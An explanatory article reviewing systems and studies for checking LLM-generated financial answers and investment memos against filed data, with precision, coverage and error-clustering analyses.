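VeriFin and three other verifiers checked the same answers. One of the three was an LLM judge. Another, FinDVer, has a model reason over retrieved passages before giving a verdict. The third, VerifierFC, generates ten lines of reasoning and picks one with a trained ranking model. The results below are for answers by Qwen3-30B. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the counts of right answers for FinDVer and VerifierFC were calculated from their precision.

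| Verifier | Right answers accepted | False accepts | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 166 | 87 | 65.6% | 100.0% |
| FinDVer | 259 | 34 | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| VerifierFC | 77 | 27 | 74.0% | 28.7% |
| VeriFin | 304 | 0 | 100.0% | 99.7% |

VeriFin accepted 83% more correct answers than the judge and no incorrect ones. It still rejected 63 correct answers, while the judge rejected about 200. The judge may be a weak baseline, because it seems to have been the same model that wrote the answers.

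The advantage nearly disappears when a stronger model writes the answers. GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 questions correctly. VeriFin rejected all three wrong answers along with 37 right ones, so an analyst who reviewed all 40 rejections would find three errors. The LLM judge accepted one of the three wrong answers and rejected about 43 right ones.

VeriFin rejected some answers because it checked them against the wrong figures. In one case, it compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with facts for 2026. In another, it mistook the net value of property and equipment for the gross value and subtracted depreciation that the company had already deducted.

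VeriFin rejected 37 right answers from GPT-5.5 and 73 from Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, though a right answer should get the same verdict whichever model wrote it. GPT-5.5 missed only three questions, so VeriFin must have rejected Qwen's right answer and accepted GPT-5.5's on at least 33 questions. The language model in the first step may have planned different checks for the two answers, or the scoring may have counted rounded answers as right when they fell outside VeriFin's tolerance.

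Hall and colleagues observed no false accepts across six answering models and three datasets. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of acceptances. GPT-5.5 had 560 on XBRLFiling, which gives a 95% interval for precision of 99.3% to 100%. Qwen2.5-7B had ten on 67 FinanceBench questions, which gives an interval of 69.2% to 100%.

The researchers also sent rejected answers back for another attempt. For Qwen3-30B on XBRLFiling, a general request to try again fixed 6.5% of them, and a request that included the solver's diagnosis fixed 46.3%. The comparison is rough because the two requests were tested on different groups of answers. Both groups also contained only answers that were actually wrong. In live use, the pipeline would also send back correct answers that the check had wrongly rejected, and a model that followed the diagnosis could replace them with wrong values that pass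 the check.

### FinVerify's five checks

An answer can match the filed facts and still rely on a report that was not public at the time, or on a definition other than the one intended in the question. *FinVerify* keeps VeriFin's approach to facts and formulas and adds checks for these errors. The last column of the table shows how often each kind of error occurred in a study of 190 wrong answers by financial agents.

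| Check | What FinVerify tests | Agent errors of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Each cited document was public by the cutoff date | 3 (1.6%) |
| Sources | The evidence contains the numbers, and they agree with filed facts where these exist | 145 (76.3%) |
| Comparability | The inputs match in period, unit, scale, company and accounting basis, and the answer is in the requested unit | 8 (4.2%) |
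| Accounting | The agent's calculation reruns correctly and agrees with the company's calculation relationships | 2 (1.1%) |
| Definitions | The formula matches the one in the question or, failing that, the registry | 32 (16.8%) |

In FinVerify, a language model extracts the numbers, quotations and labels, and fixed rules then determine which checks apply. FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes every applicable check, rejects it if any check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains.

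One question about Texas Instruments shows why the formula has to come from outside the answer. The model gave $8,946 million for the company's current assets in fiscal 2025. FinVerify's language model found four items in the excerpt that add up to exactly that amount (3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102). The numbers were real, the dates and units matched, and the addition was right. FinVerify rejected the answer only because the company's calculation relationship has a fifth item, $4,804 million of inventory, which brings the total to $13,750 million.

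The evidence behind the error study is weak. The answers come from Snorkel AI's *Finance Reasoning*, a benchmark of 79 expert-written questions on tables from 10-Ks. The benchmark uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 to score answers against a reference. FinVerify sorted the 190 wrong answers with one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 for each, and no person checked the labels.

The categories also overlap. One agent compared a Walmart ratio for fiscal 2025 with a Tesla ratio for fiscal 2024, which is an error of both dates and comparability. Another took Walmart's income from the wrong table and reported an 8.9% fall in foreign income instead of a 65.6% rise, which a labeller could blame on the source or the definition. The 76% figure for sources is therefore approximate. Even a large correction would leave arithmetic as a minor cause, though, so rerunning an agent's calculations would catch few of its errors.

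### Why precision was 76.7% in one test and 99.8% in another

The researchers tested FinVerify on five sets of answers. "Right answers coming in" is the precision a firm would get if it accepted every numerical answer.

| Answers | Right answers coming in | Verifier | Right accepted | False accepts | Wrong rejected | Right rejected | Abstained | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
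| Agent traces | 46.8% | FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 135 | 65 | 67 | 76.7% | 81.2% |
| | | LLM judge | 155 | 120 | 69 | 12 | 1 | 56.4% | 99.7% |
| XBRLFiling | 83.9% | FinVerify | 484 | 1 | 94 | 17 | 4 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| | | LLM judge | 254 | 4 | 92 | 247 | 3 | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| FinanceBench | 67.2% | FinVerify | 29 | 4 | 11 | 6 | 17 | 87.9% | 74.6% |
| | | LLM judge | 23 | 10 | 12 | 22 | 0 | 69.7% | 100.0% |
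| FinQA | 83.9% | FinVerify | 397 | 49 | 25 | 46 | 83 | 89.0% | 86.2% |
| | | LLM judge | 150 | 26 | 67 | 333 | 24 | 85.2% | 96.0% |
| TAT-QA | 90.9% | FinVerify | 501 | 43 | 4 | 13 | 39 | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| | | LLM judge | 203 | 15 | 39 | 338 | 5 | 93.1% | 99.2% |

The agent traces contain 357 answers from five models to Snorkel's questions, with a record of the steps that led to each answer. TAT-QA, like FinQA, consists of questions about tables and text in company reports.

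Coverage can make the results on the agent traces look better than they are. FinVerify reached a decision on 81.2% of the traces, but it usually rejected the answer. It accepted only 90 of the 357 answers, so an analyst would have to review the other three-quarters or do without them. It rejected 65 correct answers, nearly as many as the 69 it accepted.

Precision depends both on the verifier and on the answers it receives:

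right accepted ÷ wrong accepted = (right coming in ÷ wrong coming in) × (a ÷ f)

Here *a* is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. On the agent traces, FinVerify accepted 69 of 167 right answers (41%) and 21 of 190 wrong ones (11%), so *a* ÷ *f* is about 3.7. The ratio of right to wrong answers before verification was 167 to 190, or 0.88. Multiplying 0.88 by 3.7 gives 3.3 right answers for each wrong one among those accepted. On XBRLFiling, *a* ÷ *f* was about 93 and the ratio before verification was 501 to 96, or 5.2, which gives 484 right answers for each wrong one.

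XBRLFiling's better mix of answers accounts for a factor of about 6 in the difference between those two results, and FinVerify's better ability to separate right answers from wrong ones on XBRLFiling accounts for a factor of about 25. The next table applies the same formula to other mixes, assuming a and f stay the same.

| Wrong answers coming in | Precision if all accepted | LLM judge, agent-trace rates | FinVerify, agent-trace rates | FinVerify, XBRLFiling rates |
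|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 96.5% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 85.5% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 59.5% | 78.9% | 98.9% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 26.9% | 48.3% | 95.9% |

A judge that accepts 63% of wrong answers can thus reach 96.5% precision if enough of the answers it judges are correct. The last column is less certain than it looks, because it depends on a single false accept among 96 wrong answers. The true false-accept rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, which would lower the 95.9% to about 81%.

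The same effect appears in Hall and colleagues' results. Although they used Claude Haiku 4.5 as FinDVer's model throughout, FinDVer's precision on XBRLFiling ranged from 59.3% for answers by Llama-3.1-8B, about a fifth of which were right, to 100% for answers by GPT-5.5. A firm therefore can't infer much about its own pipeline from a vendor's precision figure unless the vendor also reports the share of wrong answers in the test, or gives a and f separately.

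FinVerify distinguishes right answers from wrong ones less well on the agent traces because the task is harder. An XBRLFiling answer is one number, while a Snorkel answer may contain several figures and a conclusion. To check a Snorkel answer, FinVerify needs several calls to a language model to identify the necessary facts, extract the agent's claims and match them to tables, and any of those calls can go wrong. The 76.7% may also be too high, since the researchers tested the five checks on the same 190 errors they had used to design them.

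### Does XBRLFiling favour these systems?

XBRLFiling's questions come from calculation relationships, and both systems use those relationships to check the answers. FinVerify found a usable relationship for 591 of the 600 questions. FinVerify also compares answers with filed facts, which normally include the subtotal that Hall and colleagues removed from the excerpt. A validator with the filing could look up Apple's $62,151 million without doing any addition.

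The FinReason Cup, a 2026 competition, shows how far such an overlap can go. One task used filings that break one of three public data-quality rules, and entrants had to give both the reported value and the value implied by the filing's structure. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a program that imitates the three rules without using a language model. It handled 680 cases in 1.4 seconds and scored 95.29% on the final test. A program also produced the reference answers, so the score mostly measures how faithfully an entrant rebuilt that program.

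Results on the other datasets better indicate how VeriFin and FinVerify would perform elsewhere. VeriFin's coverage was at least 97% on XBRLFiling for every answering model, but between 49% and 82% on FinanceBench and between 62% and 80% on TAT-DQA, another set of questions about company reports. It abstained when it could not establish a formula or connect a value to the right concept, sometimes even though the value was plainly visible. It still made no false accepts on either dataset. However, 19 of the 59 metrics in its registry are specific to FinanceBench, so a firm with other questions might see more abstentions.

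FinVerify loses more without filed data, because its five checks do little on their own. On FinQA and TAT-QA, it had only a passage and a table to work from. It rejected 25 of the 93 wrong numerical answers in FinQA and 4 of the 54 in TAT-QA, and its precision on TAT-QA was barely higher than if it had accepted every answer.

The FinVerify researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to XBRLFiling and FinanceBench from Hall and colleagues, so FinVerify can be compared directly with VeriFin, although they did not report a comparison. Of the 501 right answers to XBRLFiling, FinVerify accepted 484 and VeriFin accepted 455. FinVerify also accepted one wrong answer, while VeriFin accepted none. On FinanceBench, FinVerify accepted 29 right answers and four wrong ones, and VeriFin accepted 28 right answers and no wrong ones. The four wrong answers may be mislabelled, since each value either appears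 in the reference answer or follows from it.

XBRLFiling distorts the comparison with the LLM judge more than any other. FinVerify could read the filed data, while the judge saw an excerpt without the subtotal. The judge rejected 247 correct answers, perhaps partly because it could not find the number. In *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025), another group supplied models with every XBRL fact they needed, and 94.2% of the answers were correct and properly grounded. A judge with the same facts might therefore close much of the gap, but neither Hall and colleagues nor the FinVerify researchers tested one.

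### Wrong tags and contradictory filings

Both systems treat the filed data as correct. In a review of 10-Ks for fiscal 2024, SEC staff found a company that reported $78 million in the readable document and $78 in its XBRL data, according to XBRL US (2025). The figure was the company's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. VeriFin would check against the $78 and reject a model's correct answer of $78 million. The law firm Cooley, in *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*, also lists wrong dates, wrong business segments and subtotals that do not match their totals.

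When a subtotal disagrees with its parts, a validator that relies on the calculation relationship will reject an answer copied accurately from the filing. Abstaining and showing an analyst both values would be safer. Binding can also be ambiguous. Most of the remaining errors in Beskorovainyi's program arose where a filing had several equally plausible facts for the same concept and the question did not specify which part of the business.

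According to the SEC's *U.S. GAAP*, a review of custom tags, companies may create their own tags when the standard list has no suitable one, which can make figures harder to compare across companies. A prepared dictionary of standard concepts would not include these custom tags, so the validator would have to rely on the wording of the labels or abstain.

### Claims beyond the filed data

Much of what an analyst reads has no tags. In a 10-K, companies must tag the financial statements and their footnotes, the cover page and a few other items, such as cybersecurity and insider-trading policies. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) explains that the rest is not machine-readable. The untagged text includes most of management's commentary, where Marlow would explain why its revenue rose.

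Companies must tag financial statements in an 8-K only if the statements are revised versions of audited annual ones. The figures in a quarterly results announcement therefore usually have no tags until the company files its 10-Q, and a trading system may have acted on them by then. The SEC's proposal to allow half-yearly reports would widen this gap. Companies that chose half-yearly reporting could still announce first- and third-quarter results voluntarily, according to Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*, but no tagged 10-Q would follow. Figures in news articles have no matching filed data unless they repeat the company's own figures.

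Conclusions in words are also hard to check. One agent in the FinVerify study reported that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years, called this the majority, and concluded that Apple faced little short-term pressure. Checking the percentage would not catch the false "majority". Hall and colleagues left purely qualitative questions out of their tests, and FinVerify handles conclusions only as far as it can break them into claims about figures.

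Checking against filed data also cannot show that the filing itself is false. If Marlow had inflated its $540 million of revenue, the figure would still be a properly tagged fact and the subtotals would still add up, so VeriFin and FinVerify would both accept it. FinVerify warns that "an accepted claim is not an audit opinion", and its system is intended to help a human reviewer, not to approve outputs by itself.

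## From single claims to whole investment memos

VeriFin and FinVerify mostly check one answer at a time. An investment memo mixes figures with dates, names, comparisons and explanations, so a validator first has to split it into claims. Each additional claim is another chance for error, so a memo with 50 claims can easily contain a wrong one even if the model is right 99% of the time.

### Splitting an answer into claims

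A judge that reads a whole summary at once tends to accept it if most of it is right. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that compares each sentence with the source separately. On a set of news summaries, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported items, while one comparison model caught 21. The checker was right on 15 items that this model got wrong, eight of them because it isolated one false detail in a summary of several sentences. Another model scored nearly as well on a sample (75.0 versus the checker's 77.1), so splitting is not the only way to catch such errors.

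FinGround, a system from April 2026, checks answers to questions about company filings claim by claim. It first searches the filings' text and tables. A language model then splits the answer into claims and assigns each to one of six types, each with its own check. FinGround rewrites the claims that fail and adds new citations. The table uses invented examples about Marlow Pumps. The detection score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of bad claims that FinGround flags with the share of flagged claims that are bad.

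| Type | Example | Check | Share of claims | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Revenue was $540 million" | Compare with the table cell | 31.2% | 88.1 |
| Temporal | "Revenue rose in the second quarter" | Extract and compare the periods | 18.7% | 92.3 |
| Comparative | "Revenue grew 8%" | Redo the arithmetic | 16.8% | 89.7 |
| Entity and attribute | "Jane Smith is the finance chief" | Match the name to the role | 14.3% | 95.6 |
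| Computational | "Gross margin was 40%" | Reconstruct the formula | 13.8% | 90.2 |
| Regulatory | "SEC Rule 144 covers the sale" | Look up the rule | 5.2% | 91.8 |

FinGround scored 91.4 overall. When FinGround's developers adapted two general-purpose detectors to finance, HHEM's score rose from 76.3 to 81.7 and SelfCheckGPT's from 72.8 to 79.4. Part of the remaining gap may come from training data, since FinGround was trained on 3,200 examples and the adapted detectors on 500 and 1,000. The developers estimate that with equal data, FinGround's lead would shrink from about 10–12 points to 5–8.

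A system can also look better at checking because it found better passages, so FinGround's developers gave every system the same passages and compared how many unsupported claims remained. On FinQA questions, FinGround's rate of unsupported claims was 3.6%, 68% lower than the strongest competitor's. When FinGround used its own search software, the reduction relative to GPT-4o was 78%, but the comparison using the same passages better shows what checking adds.

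The models behind these results are old. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 wrote the test answers, and GPT-4o was also the teacher model for the detector, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. On answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a larger Llama 3, the score fell to about 88. Small errors were harder to detect, and FinGround caught 71.4% in a test of 50 claims whose figures were within 5% of the correct values. The ExxonMobil debt figure in NumTrace, which was 1.3% too low, falls in that range.

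In a four-week pilot, 24 analysts at one firm used FinGround. They strongly preferred citations to a table cell over citations to a paragraph, and said they could check a cell in seconds instead of minutes. They most valued messages that showed both figures when the answer didn't match the source. The pilot had no control group and relied on the analysts' own reports, so it shows which features they liked but not whether FinGround reduced their mistakes.

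### Rewriting the claims that fail

When a claim fails, FinGround gives the language model the evidence and asks it to correct the sentence. In one case, the model had put Apple's gross margin at 42.3%. The corrected sentence gave 45.2% and cited the row and column of the table.

About 4.1% of rewrites introduced a new error. In one case, the original answer put an improvement in operating margin at 3.2 percentage points, and the rewrite changed this to 1.2. The correct figure from the filing is 1.1 points (12.1/52.3 − 10.8/49.1). The rewrite is much closer but still wrong, and its new citation makes it look more trustworthy than the original.

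These errors become more likely when an answer needs several rewrites. The developers found a new error in 7.9% of answers with two rewritten claims and 14.3% of those with three or more. If each rewrite independently had a 4.1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of at least one would be 8.0% for two rewrites (1 − 0.959²) and 11.8% for three. In the group with three or more, rewriting the whole answer instead lowered the rate from 14.3% to 8.6%, but the group had only about 30 answers, so this difference could be due to chance.

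Rewriting a whole document can also damage its existing content and citations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five research agents to revise their reports in response to feedback. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes but damaged 16% to 28% of the content they had already covered. On one set of questions, sources initially supported 71.7% of the cited claims from Perplexity's agent, but this share fell by 55.6 points when the researchers simply asked the agent to reflect and revise. Neither better prompts nor a separate revising agent solved the problem.

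A pipeline that rewrites claims should therefore change only the sentences that failed, then check the entire memo again. The second check also catches copies of the original error. If Marlow's memo gives the wrong cash flow in its summary, table and conclusion, correcting only the summary leaves the memo inconsistent.

### Four agents and 1,440 memos

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often whole memos contain errors. The researchers chose 30 large US companies and 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. For each company in each quarter, they assembled a bundle of official documents, including the 10-Q or 10-K and the earnings release. Four agents each wrote a memo from every bundle: Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash.

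The prompt specified seven sections, a table of key figures and 900 to 1,200 words of prose, with no outside knowledge, ratings or price targets. Writing 360 memos cost about $543 with GPT-5.5 (roughly $1.50 each) and about $16 with Qwen (roughly 4 cents each).

Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the same bundle. It matched figures to a store of official facts, recalculated changes, and searched the text for evidence of explanations. Before using any evidence, it checked that the company, period, unit, definition and accounting basis agreed. Each claim received one of five labels:

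- *Verified*: the evidence supports the claim.
- *Partially verified*: the evidence supports the main statement but not every detail.
- *Unverified*: the claim is factual, but the bundle does not settle it.
- *Refuted*: matching evidence directly contradicts an important part of the claim.
- *Not applicable*: the statement is a judgment or disclaimer, such as "the outlook is constructive".

The software refuted only 1.17% to 1.77% of claims, depending on the agent, but between 36.94% and 41.11% of memos contained at least one refuted claim. Luo and colleagues call such a memo contaminated, even if its only mistake is trivial.

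### From the claim rate to the memo rate

If every claim had the same independent chance *p* of being refuted, the chance that a memo with *n* claims had at least one refuted claim would be:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Codex averaged 63.2 claims per memo with a refuted rate of 1.77%, so the formula puts the chance of at least one refuted claim in a memo at 1 − 0.9823^63.2, or about 68%. Claude averaged 49.8 claims with a refuted rate of 1.28%, which gives 1 − 0.9872^49.8, or about 47%. The actual shares of memos with at least one refuted claim were 36.94% for Codex and 40.56% for Claude. Luo and colleagues include the formula but don't use it for predictions, because they expected errors to cluster. The table compares the formula's results with the real memos.

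| Agent | Contaminated memos: formula | Contaminated memos: actual | Refuted claims per contaminated memo: formula | Refuted claims per contaminated memo: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 67.6% | 36.9% | 1.65 | 3.02 |
| Claude | 47.3% | 40.6% | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 43.4% | 40.3% | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 47.1% | 41.1% | 1.34 | 1.54 |

All four agents had fewer contaminated memos than the formula predicts and more errors in each contaminated memo, as expected when errors cluster. Codex was the most extreme, with 25 memos containing six or more refuted claims. Independent errors at its average rate would produce fewer than one such memo in 360. Differences in memo length can't explain the gap, because even Codex's shortest memo had 45 claims, and the formula gives a memo of that size a 55% chance of contamination.

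The software refuted seven of the 47 claims in a Codex memo about Home Depot, but those seven concern only four facts because the memo repeated some claims. The memo said in three sections that the company had not disclosed its growth in comparable sales, although the earnings release reported a 0.8% increase. It gave a disputed figure for sales per square foot three times, and the software refuted two of those claims. It also wrongly said that the company had not disclosed its sales inside and outside the United States.

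False claims of non-disclosure account for 132 of Codex's 402 refuted claims, compared with two for Qwen and none for Claude or DeepSeek. Without them, Codex's refuted rate would be about 1.19%, close to the other models' rates. Even at that rate, the formula gives 53%, so Codex's other errors must cluster as well. A model that misreads one table may take several wrong figures from it, and some companies' filings may be harder to read than others. The software can also create clusters by comparing several correct claims with the same wrong fact.

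The formula overestimates contamination here but is useful for setting a target. If errors were independent, the error rate would have to be only about one claim in 1,000 for 95% of 50-claim memos to contain no refuted claims. All four agents' error rates were more than ten times that.

### Four patterns of error

An investment practitioner read some of the memos from Codex, Claude and DeepSeek alongside their source documents. The researchers grouped the errors into four patterns, which can overlap, but did not count how often each occurs.

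*Time* errors describe something outside the memo's reporting period. *Unit* errors give the right item the wrong size or direction, such as reporting an 8% rise in Marlow's revenue as an 8% fall. *Context* errors come from the wrong place in the right document, such as a neighbouring row in a forecast table. *Concept* errors confuse two measures, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow, which also deducts spending on equipment and buildings.

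Time errors are the hardest for this software to catch. Suppose a memo on Marlow's second quarter says that the company has completed a takeover that it did not complete until October. Documents published in August cannot report the completion, and they are unlikely to rule it out. The software finds nothing that contradicts the claim, so it labels it unverified, and the researchers do not count unverified claims as errors.

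Such a claim may well be true, since a model released in 2026 could have learned about a 2024 takeover from its training data. But it causes harm when a firm tests a trading strategy on past quarters, because a signal for August that draws on October's news will look more accurate than it could have been at the time. A validator could flag any event dated after the newest document, but this check would miss undated claims such as "the takeover strengthens Marlow's position".

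### How far to trust the labels

The contamination rates depend on the refuted label, so people reviewed 200 claims with that label, 50 from each agent. They confirmed 188, or 94%, with similar results for all four agents. Most disagreements concerned the reporting period, the definition of a measure, or evidence that was relevant but did not contradict the claim. If 6% of Qwen's refuted claims were mislabeled, and each was the only refuted claim in its memo, the agent's contamination rate would fall from 41% to about 37%, which would not change the main finding.

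Claims wrongly labelled verified are harder to rule out. The researchers also sampled 500 claims labelled verified and chose 142 of them for closer review, but the paper has placeholders where the results should be. Even a low error rate would matter because each Codex memo has about 30 verified claims. If 1% of those were wrong and the errors were independent, about 26% of memos would contain at least one error.

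The Home Depot memo suggests that some errors get through. Under the heading "Latest Quarter Performance", it lists sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. Those add up to $153.2 billion, but the memo gives the company's total sales for the quarter as $39.7 billion. The product figures can only be for the full year, yet the software labelled all three claims partially verified. It also labelled the operating cash flow of $19.8 billion as verified, although that is half the quarter's sales and so almost certainly another full-year figure.

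The software was also inconsistent about the disputed figure of $556.90 for sales per square foot. It refuted the figure in two paragraphs but labelled the matching table row partially verified. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed rules sometimes retrieve evidence from the wrong period and suggest a language model might handle varied wording better.

### Reviewing a memo when any claim may be wrong

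A reviewer cannot tell from the prose which claim is wrong, so it is safest to check every claim. This may be less work than it sounds, because some claims repeat the same figure. Home Depot's net sales of $39.7 billion appear in five of the memo's seven sections, but a reviewer needs to look them up only once. The reviewer can check the table of key figures against the filing, then check the prose against the table.

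A reader can spot some errors without opening the filing. In the Home Depot memo, product sales exceed the company's total sales. The memo also says that no listed driver declined, but reports that decor sales fell 0.3% and operating cash flow fell 6.4%. Software can easily make such comparisons, but they miss any error that the memo repeats consistently.

If time is short, the reviewer should start with the claims that the recommendation depends on. Labels can help order the rest. In the Columbia and New York University study, an average memo had between 21 and 27 claims that were partially verified, unverified or refuted, but a reviewer who checked only those would have missed the $19.8 billion figure.

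A reviewer who finds one error should read the whole memo more closely, because errors cluster. When a reader found one refuted claim in a contaminated Codex memo, there were about two more. The reviewer should search for other copies of the same fact, then check the other figures from the same table.

Auditors often test only some of the items in an account or class of transactions, which PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US audit regulator, defines as audit sampling. Random sampling is a good way to estimate an agent's error rate over hundreds of memos, but a poor way to confirm that a single memo has no errors. If one of 50 claims is wrong, checking ten at random has only a 20% chance of finding it. With three wrong claims out of 63, as in a typical contaminated Codex memo, the chance of finding at least one is about 41%.

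Another option is to delete doubtful claims automatically. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that sets a target for whole documents instead of individual claims. To use it, a firm would have people label the claims in a set of past memos and have a model score each claim. For each memo, software would find the lowest cutoff above which every claim is correct. It would then pick one of these cutoffs that is high enough to meet the target. With 360 labelled memos and a target of 90%, that is the 325th lowest. In a new memo, the software would delete every claim that scores at or below that cutoff.

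If new memos resemble the labelled ones, at least 90% of them should then contain no false claims. The guarantee does not cover how much text remains, and an empty memo counts as correct. In tests on biographies, mathematics and general questions, strict targets often left little or nothing useful. The guarantee also failed when the questions changed or the researchers added distracting material. A cutoff based on ordinary quarters might therefore fail after a merger or a change in accounting rules. Deletion could also make a memo misleading, for example by removing a doubtful sentence about falling cash flow and keeping one about rising revenue.

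When a signal goes straight to an order, no reviewer reads the memo, but the designer can reduce the risk by limiting the signal to the claims it needs. If 1.77% of claims are refuted and errors are independent, a signal based on three claims would have about a 5% chance of containing a refuted one, compared with 68% for an average Codex memo. Checking three claims thoroughly, against filed data and by more than one method, is also far more practical than checking 63.

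## When the validator and the writer share the same wrong evidence

A validator adds little protection if it reads the same wrong evidence as the model that wrote the claim. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own research assistant answered a question about NVIDIA with figures for AMD, and that the assistant's validator accepted the answer.

### Six agents and one memory

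FinVeriQA is a prototype from San José State University that answers questions about company filings and share prices. A small decision model called Laya picks a route for each question, and the route determines which of six agents run:

- The data agent loads revenue figures and passages from filings.
- The analysis agent calculates changes in Python and writes each result as a numbered note.
- The classify agent uses the language model Mistral-7B to label the tone of each passage.
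- The market agent fetches the current share price.
- The viz agent draws charts.
- The report agent uses Mistral-7B to write a cited answer of three to six sentences.

The agents exchange evidence through a shared memory and never call one another. Each item in the memory has a value, an author, its sources and a freshness label. An agent can reuse an existing item instead of fetching it again. Leaving the arithmetic to Python made sense, since Mistral-7B got only 29 of 100 financial calculations right.

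The report agent and the validator then work through four steps:

1. Mistral-7B writes a draft from the notes and passages.
2. Software accepts the draft if every cited identifier belongs to one of those notes or passages, and every number in the draft appears in a note.
3. If the draft fails, Mistral-7B writes another, and the software applies the same test.
4. If the second draft also fails, the software fills in a template from the notes.

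The test in steps 2 and 3 is:

cited IDs ⊆ IDs of the notes and passages, and numbers in the draft ⊆ numbers in the notes

Every number that passes therefore comes from Python. But if a note is wrong, these steps will not reveal it, and even the template will repeat the error.

### Two answers about the wrong company

On 6 November 2026, the researchers asked, "How did NVIDIA's revenue and margins change last quarter?" FinVeriQA routed the question correctly and replied that revenue was $7.10 billion, up 7.6% from the previous quarter and 31.5% from a year earlier. The arithmetic was right, but the figures came from a sample file about AMD that the data agent had loaded. When the researchers asked about the tone and outlook in Alphabet's latest 10-K, the system reused the AMD items in its memory. The validator accepted both answers on the first attempt.

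| Fault | Why it passed | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's data appeared under NVIDIA's and Alphabet's names | The numbers were in the notes | Compare the company in each note with the company in the question |
| Both answers cited passage P2 for a sentence that it does not contain | P2 exists | Test whether the cited passage supports the sentence |
| The NVIDIA answer omitted margins, and the Alphabet answer omitted the count of positive and negative passages | The validator does not test completeness | Compare the answer with each part of the question |
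| The Alphabet answer reused AMD's items from memory | The items were available | Label each item with its company, period, filing and route, and reuse it only if they match |

The sentences cited to P2 match the sixth and seventh sample passages, so the prompt and the source list probably number the passages differently. A support check could catch the mismatch using only the shared memory.

The company check needs notes that name the company, but a typical note reads only "Revenue FY2025 Q2: $7.10B, up 7.6% QoQ". Even with company names, the check would have passed AMD's figures if the data agent had labelled them as NVIDIA's. To catch that error, the validator would have had to fetch NVIDIA's own filing separately.

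### Changing one figure in the evidence

Rajpurohit and colleagues then tested shared errors under controlled conditions. They took 60 questions from FinRank, a benchmark based on 10-Ks and 10-Qs, each with a passage that contains the answer. They multiplied the correct figure in each passage by 0.73, 0.82, 1.18 or 1.27 and left everything else unchanged. For example, Marlow Pumps' revenue of $540 million might become $637 million.

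Some designers ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among its answers as a sign of accuracy. When Mistral-7B answered each question five times, its average agreement was 0.55 with the original passages and 0.59 with the altered ones. Its most common answer was right half the time with the original passages and never with the altered ones.

The fall to zero was almost inevitable, because the scorer matched each answer to the closest figure in the passage and the right figure was no longer there. Agreement did not fall, which is the more useful result because an analyst watching it would have had no warning that the evidence had changed.

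The researchers repeated the test on 40 questions with DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model that reasons before answering. Its accuracy fell from 0.35 to 0.03, and agreement among its five answers to each question fell from 0.26 to 0.20, the level at which no two answers agree. In this case, agreement was too low to suggest that the answers were correct.

The researchers also compared two checks on the answers to the altered passages. The shared-evidence check accepts an answer if its number appears in the passage the model read. The original-passage check accepts it only if the number appears in the unaltered version.

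| Model | Answers | Errors caught by the shared-evidence check | Errors caught by the original-passage check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 35% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 40 | 68% | 90% |

Because the two versions differ in only one figure, these results also show which errors each check caught.

| Number in the answer | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Shared-evidence check | Original-passage check |
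|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither version | 21 | 27 | Catches it | Catches it |
| Only in the altered version | 25 | 9 | Misses it | Catches it |
| In both versions | 14 | 4 | Misses it | Misses it |

The shared-evidence check caught none of the 34 answers that repeated the altered figure. It caught only answers in which the model gave a number that was in neither the original passage nor the altered one. The original-passage check caught all 34, but it missed answers that used the wrong number from the passage.

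This breakdown is approximate because the software matched numbers by their significant figures. Half of Mistral-7B's answers to the unaltered passages were wrong, yet neither check caught any of them. This is unexplained and odd, given that 21 of its answers to the altered passages contained numbers found in neither version.

The 77% and 90% figures are upper bounds because the software already had the correct passage. A live validator would have to find that passage in a separate copy, and the copy would have to be correct. Search failures alone could remove much of the benefit, since standard queries in NumTrace often missed some of the necessary evidence.

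The benefit also depends on how often shared evidence is wrong. Rajpurohit and colleagues altered every passage in the test. If only one passage in 100 had such an error, then based on Mistral-7B's results, switching to the original-passage check would catch about four errors per 1,000 answers that the shared-evidence check would miss. That may still be worthwhile for a trading system.

### What makes a source independent

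A source is independent of an error if the error could not have reached it by the same route. Fetching Marlow's 10-Q or its XBRL data again would expose a figure that the pipeline had corrupted in memory, but not a mistake that Marlow's accountants made before filing.

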